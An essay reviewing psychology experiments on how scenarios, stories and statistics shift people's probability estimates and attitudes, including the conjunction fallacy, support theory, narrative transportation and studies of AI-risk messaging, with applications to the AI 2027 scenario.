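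It is hard to say how far to trust this research. Sherman and colleagues list six earlier studies in which imagining or explaining an outcome made it seem more likely, and agreement among several teams is some evidence for the effect. But most of the research dates from a time when psychologists did not register their hypotheses in advance and journals seldom published studies that found no effect, so the direction of the effect is more credible than any estimate of its size.

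### When more detail seems more likely

Readers of a scenario have to imagine a whole chain of events. The chain can't be more probable than its last event alone, because the last event happens whenever the whole chain does. For any events A and B, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). People who judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events commit the conjunction fallacy.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth position. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in the sixth position, so the second number should have been at least as large as the first, but "ing" words come to mind more easily.

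Tversky and Kahneman's best-known case is Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who worried about discrimination and demonstrated against nuclear power as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The description sounds much more like a feminist than a bank teller, and the students seem to have judged by resemblance.

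Participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of a new group of 75, 57% still rated the combination of bank teller and feminist as more probable. When 60 students were asked which statement they would rather bet $10 on, 56% chose the combination. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several courses still made the error.

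Knowledge of the subject didn't prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely partial paralysis. On average across the problems, 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of a typical symptom and a rare one as more probable than the rare one alone. Experts on AI may be just as prone to this error.

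The conjunction fallacy doesn't appear every time. In 2021 Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated a later experiment on it with 1,032 participants and found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the result as mixed. Whether the fallacy appears evidently depends a lot on which detail a writer adds and to what description.

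Details that suggest a cause are especially effective at making an outcome seem probable. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and 58% wrongly thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the man over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr G., the error rate fell to 29%. The numbers of men over 55 and of heart attacks in the population were the same in both versions, but Mr G.'s age could not help explain Mr F.'s heart attack.

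Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another problem about a smuggler under police investigation, one group of students ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" as more likely than a different group ranked "killed one of his employees". Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to make an act seem more likely when it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely itself, and wouldn't have occurred to people unprompted. Scenario writers generally want the same qualities in a plot development.

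They then tested forecasts directly by questioning 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion plus the suspension. For a large fall in American oil consumption, the mean similarly rose from 0.22% to 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in prices.

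The LessWrong essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies this to futurists and asks readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. It also points out that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

But the same feature of the design allows a more charitable explanation. The forecasters who saw the bare question may not have thought of Poland. If so, the others had been given a plausible route to the outcome and could reasonably give a higher number. The first group's 0.14% would then be too low, rather than the second group's 0.47% too high. Tversky and Kahneman instead think that people start from how likely a suspension would be if Russia had already invaded, and don't adjust far enough for the chance that it won't invade. Suppose a forecaster gives the invasion a 1% chance and thinks a suspension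 would follow 20% of the time. She should give the two together a 0.2% chance, but the 20% pulls her estimate upwards.

The results can't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters for AI scenarios. A reader who had never thought of an AI company hiding a problem from its own government learns of the possibility when she reads a story about it, and perhaps should raise her estimate of its probability. But she should raise it for the outcome in general, and still consider that outcome more likely than the story's specific version of it.

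Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. One reason is the conjunction fallacy. The other is that scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's programme succeeds step by step. Many things might stop it, but none of them alone would make as convincing a story.

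### Parts that add up to more than the whole

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation for results like these. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description brings some amount of evidence to mind, which they call its support, written s. When a person weighs a hypothesis H against an alternative A, her judged probability is:

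P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

A detailed description usually brings more evidence to mind than a general one. People give a higher probability for death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than for death from "natural causes". Psychologists call this the unpacking effect.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader wonders whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040. In her mind, "a catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no catastrophe" has a support of 8, so she says 2/10, or 20%. Only three kinds of catastrophe are possible in this example: an engineered pandemic, a coup by the people who control the AI, and an AI that escapes human control. At most one can happen, and each has a support of 1 once somebody names it. If a question lists all three together, their total support is 3, and she says 3/11, or 27%. If she judges each separately against "anything else", she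 compares 1 with roughly 8, because the two catastrophes she isn't thinking about add almost nothing to the support for so vague a phrase. She gives each 1/9, or 11%, for a total of 33%. Her estimate has risen from 20% to 33%, although she has learned nothing except perhaps that the three possibilities exist.

People might take a list as a hint that the person asking thinks the items are important. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had participants take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Participants had no reason to take a random digit as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

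The theory also implies that evidence which fits several hypotheses makes each of them seem more likely. For example, a sudden jump in the ability of AI systems fits both a story in which AI takes over and one in which AI cures most diseases, so somebody who considers the two stories separately may become more confident in both.

Support theory's formula predicts that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to exactly 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% and proposed a revised theory. Their findings challenge the formula but don't contradict the unpacking effect.

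Unpacking may even improve a judgement. If the reader in the example had never considered an engineered pandemic, her 20% may well have been too low, just as the forecasters' 0.14% may have been. But when a set of scenarios covers every possibility and no two can happen together, their probabilities must add up to 100%, so a total above 100% is certainly a mistake.

### What happened when experts used scenarios

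Consultants had long told businesses that imagining a wide range of futures would cure them of overconfidence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, tested this by having experts work through scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy. He reports the test in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

According to a summary on the economics site Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards they judged every outcome more likely, and for Canada the average expert's total was 158%. Tetlock describes experts following ever more specific paths, in which Quebec secedes, the Maritimes cling to Ontario and Alberta flirts with the United States. He writes that "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", and that it becomes harder to keep the other possibilities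 in mind.

Tetlock's book distinguishes foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily criticise their own, from hedgehogs, who fit everything into one big theory. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but they did worse in this exercise, which most inflated the probabilities given by foxes working in their own specialism. Hedgehogs dismissed the odder scenarios and so avoided the error. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, adds that the effect was greater for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same, and that it grew as the scenarios became more detailed.

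Scaling the numbers back down to 100% doesn't remove the distortion if some outcomes have grown proportionally more than others. Suppose an expert begins by giving a united Canada 70% and each of three kinds of break-up 10%. After the exercise she gives unity 80% and each break-up 26%, for a total of 158%. If she divides everything by 1.58, her numbers are coherent again, but unity has fallen from 70% to 51% and the total for the break-ups has risen from 30% to 49%. Something like this may have happened to the foxes. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, whereas foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had reached during the exercise.

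The exercise also made forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than the total of 158%, which is a mistake whatever happened to Canada. Because Canada stayed together, anything that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to hurt accuracy. Quebec's voters came within about one percentage point of choosing sovereignty in 1995, and if a few more had chosen it, the same exercise might have appeared to improve forecasts. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, which seems right.

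Some of what scenario consultants promise could still be true. Overconfidence often takes the form of a range that is too narrow. A manager who is sure that oil will cost between $60 and $80 a barrel might say between $40 and $120 after working through several scenarios, and be right more often. Taking every possibility more seriously could improve her range while making her probabilities worse. Experts also tend to misremember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, and Tetlock found that exercises about conditions that had actually existed partly corrected this. However, exercises about alternative histories again produced probabilities that added up to well over 100%.

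Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining scenarios with explicit probability estimates. Scenarios are used to identify possibilities that forecasters might overlook, and the forecasters then estimate how likely each scenario is without relying on how convincing the story felt.

### Reading one scenario or several

A person who reads a single scenario sees one future in detail and has to weigh it against all the others at once. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, discuss how people judging one possibility out of many treat the rest as a single leftover category. Under support theory, this makes the alternatives seem weaker than they would if listed individually. A single scenario should therefore inflate the probability that readers assign to the future it describes.

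The two endings of AI 2027 only partly solve this problem, because both follow the same path until the autumn of 2027. They let a reader compare what might happen after the committee's vote. But a slump in investment in 2026 or a war over Taiwan before Agent-4 exists is still in the leftover category, and the shared path seems more likely than it should. The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios help more, since one of them describes a plateau in AI progress.

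Tetlock's problem also arises with several scenarios, though. Each future may come to seem more likely than before, and the dramatic ones may gain more than the plateau. A reader of several scenarios can catch the error by adding up her probabilities. She would do best to write down a probability for each broad outcome before she starts, including one for "something else", and make them total 100%. After reading, she can do the same again and look for reasons that justify each change. The soft drink study suggests that she shouldn't rely on her memory of the first set.

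These experiments don't show how much a reader of AI 2027 should change her mind. Carroll's students had no reason to raise their estimate of Carter's chances after imagining his victory, so any increase was a mistake. A reader of AI 2027 gets arguments, data and footnotes, some of which may be good reasons to think an intelligence explosion more likely. The experiments show that imagining an outcome can raise probability estimates without such reasons, but not how much of the increase after reading a long, argued document comes from imagining alone. Spending hours with a text instead of 20 seconds could increase that share because the reader has more to picture, or reduce it because she has time to think of objections.

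Tversky and Kahneman tested whether an explicit argument can overcome a strong impression. They showed 58 students two arguments about Linda. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Only 35% found the valid argument more convincing. In another problem, students chose which of two sequences of coloured die rolls to bet on. Most picked the longer sequence, which looked more typical of the die, even though it contained the whole of the shorter one and so couldn't be more likely to appear. When a new group of 88 saw the arguments for both choices, 76% recognised the valid one. Tversky and Kahneman think the bet helped because it made people consider when one choice would pay and the other wouldn't. A reader of AI 2027 can do the same by comparing a bet on its "race" ending with a bet on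 an AI takeover by any route before the end of 2030, which wins whenever the first bet does.

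## Experiments on stories, statistics and simulated experience

Readers of AI 2027 spend an hour or two following one connected story, which is very different from picturing a glass of juice for 20 seconds. If stories change people through imagined experience, the most absorbed readers should change the most. Psychologists have tested this with stories about murder, friendship and illness.

### What absorption does to a reader

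Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call this absorption narrative transportation, a state in which attention, imagery and feeling all focus on the events of a story. They measure it by asking readers to rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, such as "I could picture myself in the scene of the events described in the narrative". Other statements cover how vividly readers pictured particular characters, how much the story moved them, and whether they kept noticing the room around them. Noticing the room lowers the score.

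Green and Brock suggest three ways transportation might change beliefs. An absorbed reader may argue back less, she may come to care about the characters, and the story may feel more like something that happened to her.

In three of their experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping centre. In the largest, with 274 students, the half who were more absorbed in the story thought such killings were more common than the other half did. The difference was about 0.3 standard deviations (SD), enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 62nd percentile. The more absorbed readers also thought the world less just. One murder is almost no evidence of how common murders are, so these readers seem to have drawn a conclusion that the story couldn't support.

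Green and Brock tested whether people who already considered the world violent found the story more gripping, using another 50 students who had answered the same questions some weeks before reading. The students' earlier beliefs didn't predict how absorbed they became. In a different experiment, 69 students went back over the text and circled whatever rang false. The less absorbed half circled about 11 passages on average, and the more absorbed half about 4. That fits the idea that absorption quietens objections, but it would also happen if noticing false passages kept people from becoming absorbed.

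To test whether absorption changes beliefs, Green and Brock varied how absorbed readers were. They used a fable about a boy and his dog, starving on an ice floe, who each resist killing the other and are rescued. Some students read it normally, while others had to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grade pupil. The word hunt lowered the average transportation score from 64 to 59. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's message about loyalty, normal readers averaged 4.86, word hunters 4.65, and people who had read an unrelated story or none at all 4.50. The story's effect was therefore less than half as large among the less absorbed readers. But the word hunters also remembered the plot slightly less well. When Green and Brock adjusted for this using a recall test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant after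 an adjustment based on the thoughts readers wrote down. The experiment supports a causal role for absorption, but not strongly.

Green and Brock also tested whether knowing that a story is invented changes its effect on readers. Some students read "Murder at the Mall" as a newspaper report, others as magazine fiction and, in one experiment, others as a doctor's dream. The label didn't affect how absorbed they became, and it had little effect on most of their beliefs. But many students hadn't taken in the label, including 91 in the largest experiment who could not say correctly whether the story was true. In the experiment with 69 students, those who correctly remembered reading the story as a true report favoured restricting psychiatric patients more than those who correctly remembered reading it as fiction.

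The fable gave a better test, because readers had to confirm the label before they started, and nearly all still knew it afterwards. Again the label made no detectable difference. But with only about 80 readers for each label, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. A fable can make a point about loyalty as well as a true story can, but a label should matter a great deal to someone estimating how often something happens. So the finding doesn't show that people treat forecasts and fiction alike, though it does suggest that labelling a scenario as one or the other at the top will influence readers less than its writers hope.

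Readers may judge a text by how realistic it seems. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (Green, 2004), 152 undergraduates read a story about a gay man attending his college fraternity's reunion. Those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. However, a sound forecast of something unprecedented may seem less realistic than a fabricated story.

### Stories compared with numbers

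Pooling many experiments gives a better estimate of how much stories usually influence people. *Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) compared people exposed to a story with people who weren't. The average correlation between exposure and agreement with the story was 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.17 for intentions. With two groups of equal size, a correlation r corresponds to a difference of 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations, so these effects are between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but only five studies measured it.

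These figures show that a story is better than nothing. Whether it is better than the same case made with numbers depends on the outcome. *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence* (Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) found that statistics had the stronger effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had the stronger effect on what people intended to do. *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that statistics were more persuasive when people were not emotionally engaged, and that anecdotes were more persuasive when the subject was a severe threat, a matter of health or something that affected the reader personally.

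An AI catastrophe would be a severe threat, but many people don't yet feel it as one, so it is unclear which of these findings applies. Most of the pooled studies also compare a count of cases with one example, such as a table of side effects with one patient's account. Nobody can count AI takeovers, so the numbers in a scenario are forecasts, which readers may trust less than counts of real cases.

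### What is left after a day, or two weeks

Most experiments measure beliefs within minutes. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, measured them again a day later. Participants saw either a tally of reviews or a description of one reviewer's experience, then estimated how well reviewers had rated hypothetical products. By the next day, the tally's effect on their estimates had faded by 73% and the story's by 32%.

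Statistics had the larger effect at first, as Graeber and colleagues also found, so whether the story has the larger effect after a day depends on the size of the initial gap. Suppose a statistic moves a reader's estimate by 20 points and a story moves it by 12. A day later, 27% of the statistic's effect remains, or 5.4 points, and 68% of the story's, or 8.2 points. The story's effect will be larger after a day whenever its initial effect was more than 27/68, or about 40%, of the statistic's.

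Graeber and colleagues attribute the gap to memory: people later recall the story about a product more easily than the number. For AI 2027, this suggests that a reader will remember the committee's 6–4 vote long after forgetting the authors' median dates. A researcher who questions readers only as they finish will therefore overestimate the numbers' lasting influence. But the products were imaginary and the delay was only a day, so these percentages can't be used to predict what a reader of a long scenario will believe after a year.

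People also learn facts from fiction. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts from Fiction*, had participants read short stories containing correct and incorrect claims about the world, then gave them a general knowledge test. Both kinds of claim turned up more often in the answers of participants who had read them. Participants often thought they had known the answers before the experiment. If scenarios work the same way, readers of AI 2027 will learn real facts about computing from it, but some may also remember an invented detail as news they read elsewhere.

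*Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) reports an experiment in which 81 people read a story containing true or false assertions. The story had a larger effect on their beliefs after two weeks than immediately, a pattern psychologists call a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that readers at first discount a claim because it came from fiction, then remember the claim but forget its source.

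That seems to conflict with the 32% loss in one day. Both results could hold if Appel and Richter's readers had a reason for doubt that they could forget, while participants in the product experiment had none. But 81 readers are too few to establish that fiction generally becomes more persuasive with time, so the slower fading of stories is the safer finding.

### After the correction

On the information account, people who learn that a story was wrong should go back to what they thought before. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) tested this with 1,500 people in *Learning From False Stories*. Participants estimated what share of analysts had rated each of several imaginary companies positively. With no information, the right answer was 50%. They then learned one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a paragraph praising or criticising the company's leaders. Finally, the researchers told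 them whether the verdict was about this company or a different one.

If the material was about a different company, participants should have returned to 50%. Those who had seen only the verdict ended up 1.3 points away from 50%, in the direction of the verdict, and those who had also seen the story ended up 4.2 points away. The difference remained at about 3 points when participants knew before seeing the material that it was irrelevant, so a failure to undo an earlier calculation can't explain it.

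Musolff and colleagues think the story makes people mentally simulate a good or bad company, and that the simulation lingers. In another experiment, people rated how vividly they could picture the company at 3.7 on a seven-point scale after an irrelevant story, compared with 3.0 after the verdict alone. People also recorded themselves describing the company, and software rated the emotional tone of their voices. The gap in tone between positive and negative verdicts was about twice as large after a story. Some people were unaware of any influence, since the judgments of those who denied having used the irrelevant story had still moved by about 1 point.

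Musolff and colleagues say the stories had to be favourable or unfavourable to have this effect, because a bland description of offices and products added only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error weakens this result, because it runs from −0.7 to 2.4 points and the favourable and unfavourable stories in written form had an effect of 2.4 points.

Three points out of 100 is a small remaining effect, but it came from single paragraphs about companies participants had no reason to care about. The former officials who played Dark Winter spent two days in a simulated epidemic with an infection rate that was probably far too high. Hearing about the mistake afterwards would presumably not have removed everything they took from the game.

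Telling a story to correct misinformation doesn't seem to work better than correcting it plainly. Ecker and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches, testing people both immediately and after a delay, and found that stories were no more effective.

### The As-If Machine

In all these experiments people read about somebody else. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had people write about themselves, which makes it the most direct test of imagined experience so far. A participant first answers questions about her daily life. Language models use her answers to write an opening scene, predict how the event would affect her, and turn both into a plot. She then continues the scene in her own words. Whenever she pauses, the system suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore. Participants accepted about one suggestion in six.

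The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. Participants spent six minutes writing about needing a specialist doctor and having to wait 14 months because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. The second, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted an ordinary day. Afterwards, participants rated how close the issue felt to their own lives (for example, how clearly they could imagine its effects on them) and answered questions about policy.

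Ashkinaze and colleagues used two control groups. One read an expert-written vignette on the same issue, to test whether writing one's own story has an effect beyond that of reading a conventional one. This comparison also helps account for participants guessing what the researchers want to hear, since people who read a persuasive vignette can guess too. The other group used the same writing system but wrote about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours. Comparing against this group removes any effect of enjoying the tool or spending time on a creative task.

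| Effect of writing about the issue (SD) | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading the vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading the vignette | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The effect on closeness is large and almost identical for two very different issues, but the effect on policy attitudes is neither large nor consistent. Even the 0.16 SD effect for science funding comes from a comparison with people who read the vignette, and they supported science funding slightly less than people who had written about celebrities and colours. That difference was probably chance, but it makes the effect look larger.

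Ashkinaze and colleagues think attitudes to science funding were harder to move because people had already made up their minds. The news had covered science funding about 30 times as much as satellite cybersecurity, and political ideology predicted people's views on it better. This is plausible, but the experiments also measured attitudes differently. The science funding experiment used two questions, one of which asked what percentage of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health. The answers varied so widely that a real change would have been hard to see. The satellite cybersecurity experiment used seven sliders about importance, spending and voting.

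Neither control group received the same information in a plain list. The vignette about science funding described how a new therapy cured a girl's cancer, and had nothing to do with waiting for a specialist. The satellite vignette, a scenario from a NATO workshop, was much closer to what participants wrote about, but people who wrote their own stories may still have learned things that it didn't mention.

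Many of the participants clearly learned something. About a third of the comments on what had worked in the satellite experiment described discovering how much of daily life depends on satellites, including card and phone payments. One participant wrote, "I realized that a lot of what I use works on these systems." She got this information by imagining an evening in her own life.

### Newcomers to an issue

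The information account predicts that people who know little about an issue will change most, and they did. Among those who rated their familiarity with science funding at 1 or 2 out of 7, writing raised closeness by 0.55 SD and policy support by 0.32 SD compared with the vignette. Among everyone else, closeness rose by 0.16 SD and policy support didn't change.

The results for satellites help to separate the effect of information from that of experience. Compared with unrelated writing, co-writing raised closeness by 1.22 SD among people unfamiliar with the issue and 0.62 SD among the rest. Compared with reading the vignette, it raised closeness by 0.40 and 0.37 SD. By subtraction, reading the vignette alone raised closeness by about 0.8 SD among newcomers and 0.25 SD among the others. So newcomers seem to have gained a great deal from being told what a satellite attack would do, in whatever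 form, and writing themselves into the scenario seems to have added a similar amount for both groups. If so, both accounts explain part of the change in closeness. The subtraction is a rough guide, since the experiment wasn't designed for it and the margins of error are wide.

The more familiar group included everyone who answered 3 or more out of 7, so its members were not experts. The experiments therefore don't show how a simulated experience would affect someone who has worked on an issue for ten years.

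Knowing about a story's subject can also make the story more absorbing. Readers in Green's study were more absorbed in the reunion story if they knew about fraternities or had gay friends or relatives. People who work at AI companies may therefore find it easier than newcomers to imagine themselves in a scenario about AI, even though newcomers may have the most to learn from it.

### Does closeness change minds about policy?

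Ashkinaze and colleagues expected that writing about an issue would make it feel closer, and that this closeness would increase support for policies that address it. The results of their statistical model are consistent with this. For satellites, writing had a 0.54 SD effect on attitudes compared with the vignette, and the model attributes 0.24 SD of that effect to closeness.

Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that closeness caused the change. They randomly assigned people to write or read, but couldn't randomly assign them to feel close to the issue. Participants also answered the questions about closeness and policy in the same sitting. Someone who came away convinced that satellites need protection might for that reason say that the issue feels relevant to her life. Or a third factor, such as a tendency to worry, might raise both answers. They calculated that,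 to explain away the result, such a factor would have to create a correlation between the unexplained parts of closeness and attitudes of about 0.4 in the first experiment and 0.6 in the second. Those correlations are substantial, but possible between answers given minutes apart.

The control groups give a further reason to doubt that closeness drives support. Reading the satellite vignette raised closeness by about 0.5 SD compared with unrelated writing. Across participants, each SD of closeness went with 0.62 SD more support, so if closeness were driving support, the vignette should have raised support by about 0.3 SD. It raised support by only 0.12 SD. The science funding vignette raised closeness by more than 0.4 SD but didn't raise support at all. Writing the story probably also affects support in some way other than through closeness. People may be more convinced by consequences they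 have worked out for themselves.

A feeling of control doesn't appear to explain the effect. Participants who felt more in control of their stories were no more supportive of the policies and felt only slightly closer to the issue, although Perla and McGrady thought that wargames affect players because the players help to make the story. Absorption in the story, or "transportation", also mattered less than expected. In the model, writing increased transportation only to the extent that it increased closeness to the issue, though the researchers had to assume that closeness comes first.

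Some participants explained why a story hadn't changed their political views. One had thought more about the effects on their own life than about how the country pays for research. Others objected to the details. The 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise, because it made the problem concrete, and criticism, because participants didn't believe it. One called the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Writers of AI scenarios face the same difficulty, since a precise date or number makes a scenario easier to picture but also easier to reject.

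All these measurements came straight after the task, so nobody knows whether six minutes of writing still makes an issue feel closer a month later. An event also doesn't have to be likely to feel close. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that someone could use the same system to make an invented risk feel personal.

### Which outcomes fit which account

Factual knowledge fits the information account, because people learn what a text tells them and don't need a story to do so. But the account also has to allow for readers learning false facts as readily as true ones. Judgements of quantity and likelihood fit it fairly well at first, when statistics have a larger effect than stories. They fit less well after a day or after a correction, when stories keep more of their effect than statistics do.

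The results on closeness best support the imagined-experience account. People who wrote about their own lives felt closer to an issue than people who read an expert's story about it, even when they were already fairly familiar with the issue.

Neither account fully explains how texts change people's concern. In *(Un-)scientifically Spun*, Banerjee and Momsen (2025) gave 2,346 Americans one of several short texts about carbon dioxide emissions. Texts on the harms of emissions raised concern and texts on supposed benefits lowered it, as the information account would predict. But each text came in a scientific and an unscientific style, with the same number of facts in the same order, and the unscientific style changed people's concern more. Facts alone can't explain that difference, and style isn't a form of imagined experience either.

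Policy support doesn't reliably follow from either. It rose for satellites but hardly changed for science funding, although closeness rose equally in both. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with first-person stories about a dispute over school zones. Stories built on experiences created more respect and trust than stories built on opinions, but they didn't change readers' positions on diversity in education.

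Banerjee and Momsen tested whether what people read about carbon dioxide affected their actions. After reading, participants could do a tedious task, picking out certain two-digit numbers from up to ten pages, and each correct page earned €3 for a charity that offsets emissions. People who had read about the harm did not do significantly more of the task than people who had read about the benefits.

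## Experiments and surveys with messages about AI risk

Researchers have also run several experiments that, unlike those above, tested messages about the dangers of AI. The messages ranged from a short story about one victim to a single date. All were far shorter than AI 2027, and most described dangers much easier to picture than an AI takeover.

### One victim or many

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues describe an experiment with short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. Each of the 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

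Concern rose after every story. But there was no comparison group that did not read about an AI risk, so some of the rise may have come from asking people the same question again just after telling them about a danger. The difference between the two versions is better evidence. Readers of the single-victim stories ended up 0.06 points more concerned than readers of the statistics (p = 0.016).

Ward and colleagues don't give the response scale in their post. A difference of 0.06 points would be 1.5% of the distance between the lowest and highest answers on a five-point scale, and 1% on a seven-point scale. If the figure is in standard deviations, it would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. In every case, the post's advice to use vivid stories is based on a real but very small advantage.

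Readers also rated how vivid the stories were, and Ward and colleagues attribute 0.04 of the 0.06 points to vividness. They call the single-victim stories more vivid in the text of their post but less vivid in a chart caption. The caption is almost certainly wrong. They coded single-victim stories as 1 and statistical ones as 2, and the effect through vividness was negative. If the statistical stories had been more vivid, that result would mean that vividness made people less concerned, which is much less plausible. Even so, the result doesn't prove that vividness caused the concern, because people who were already worried by a story may have rated it as more vivid for that reason.

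The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one set in a hypothetical future. The others came from news reports. This result might encourage scenario writers, but the future setting may not explain it, because a nerve agent differs from a biased camera in many other ways. One reader of the LessWrong copy of the post doubted that the finding applies to extinction, because specific accounts of it seem to backfire. The experiment can't settle this, as none of the stories that Ward and colleagues list involves an AI takeover. A reader on the EA Forum objected that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also come to understand something true.

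### Killer robots

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction has this effect in an experiment published in 2018, which they also describe on the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their opinions on autonomous weapons and which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, which reminded them of the films before they gave their opinions.

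The reminder had no significant effect overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The study did not randomly assign how much science fiction people had watched, so fans may oppose such weapons for some other reason. The order of the questions was random, which makes the reminder's effect more credible, but that effect appeared only among the keenest fans.

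When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views, most raised philosophical, moral or tactical objections, and few mentioned science fiction. This suggests the films matter little, although people often can't tell what has influenced them, as the experiments with false stories about companies showed. Also, nobody watched a film during the study. A brief reminder of *The Terminator* is not much like watching the whole film, so the result is more about references to fiction than about fiction itself.

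Michael Horowitz reports in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that public support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary.

### Headlines about extinction

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences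 in style wouldn't affect the results.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three false positives even if the headlines had no effect, so "not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

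| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline, p = 0.051) | +0.11 (not significant) |

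Only the last row offers any support for the idea of distraction, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce that result. A simple average of the two results is about −0.15 on a ten-point scale, so a slight distraction effect remains possible. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

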